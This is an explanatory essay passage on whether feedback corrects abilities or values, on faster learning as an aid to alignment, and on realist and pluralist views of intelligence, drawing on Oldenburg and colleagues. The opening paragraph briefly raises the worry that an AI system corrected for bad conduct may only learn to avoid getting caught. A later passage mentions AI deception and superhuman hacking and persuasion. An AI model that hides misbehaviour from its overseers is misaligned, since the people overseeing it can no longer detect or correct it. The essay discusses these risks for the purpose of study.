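This is a good argument that reality corrects abilities more readily than values, though correcting abilities is often harder than it suggests. The Aché novices got feedback every time an animal escaped, and they didn't measurably improve. People who prepare cassava badly may not discover the mistake until they lose the use of their legs. Values also get some correction from outside, because a person who treats others cruelly may lose friends or go to prison. But that only changes her values if she cares about why she was punished. Otherwise it may just teach her to avoid getting caught, and people have the same worry about AI systems.

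The person who had asked about humans accepted most of this but thought faster learning could also help with alignment. A language model may already understand human values from its training text, but it is difficult to get it to act on them. If reviewers have 1,000 hours and the model needs 10,000 examples, they can spend six minutes checking each one. If it needs only 100, they can spend ten hours on each. Machines that learned as efficiently as people might therefore be easier to teach well, even if bad teaching also made them more dangerous.

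### One intelligence or many

People who agree about all this evidence can still disagree about the risk because they have different ideas of what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views at opposite ends of a spectrum. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and its surroundings, and that no common scale can rank them.

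The desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. This method works very well on featureless sand but would be terrible in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem in different ways, while a pluralist would say that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the person comparing them.

Realists take the range of things humans can do as a sign of how far one capacity can reach. They expect a machine with more of that capacity to surpass people at everything, including deception, so they see superintelligence as the main danger. Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists tend to look for alignment methods that work everywhere and to favour regulating AI systems by how capable they are.

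Pluralists see human abilities as a set of solutions to human problems, and so as a poor guide to what a machine will be able to do. Oldenburg and colleagues associate this view with concern about present harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation. Pluralists tend to prefer rules for each use of AI, and Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example.

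Realism and pluralism are less closely tied to the size of the risk than this contrast suggests, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers hold intermediate positions. A realist who expected the single capacity to grow slowly could be fairly calm. A pluralist could be very worried about a system that was bad at most things but superhuman at hacking and persuasion, since those two abilities might be enough to cause enormous damage.

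Oldenburg and colleagues also concede that "intelligence" loses much of its meaning on the pluralist view, because every species that survives would count as intelligent in its own niche. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful to study, such as how dangerous one agent is to another. Researchers who did so could ask whom a particular AI system might harm, and in what circumstances, without first deciding whether it was more general than a human.
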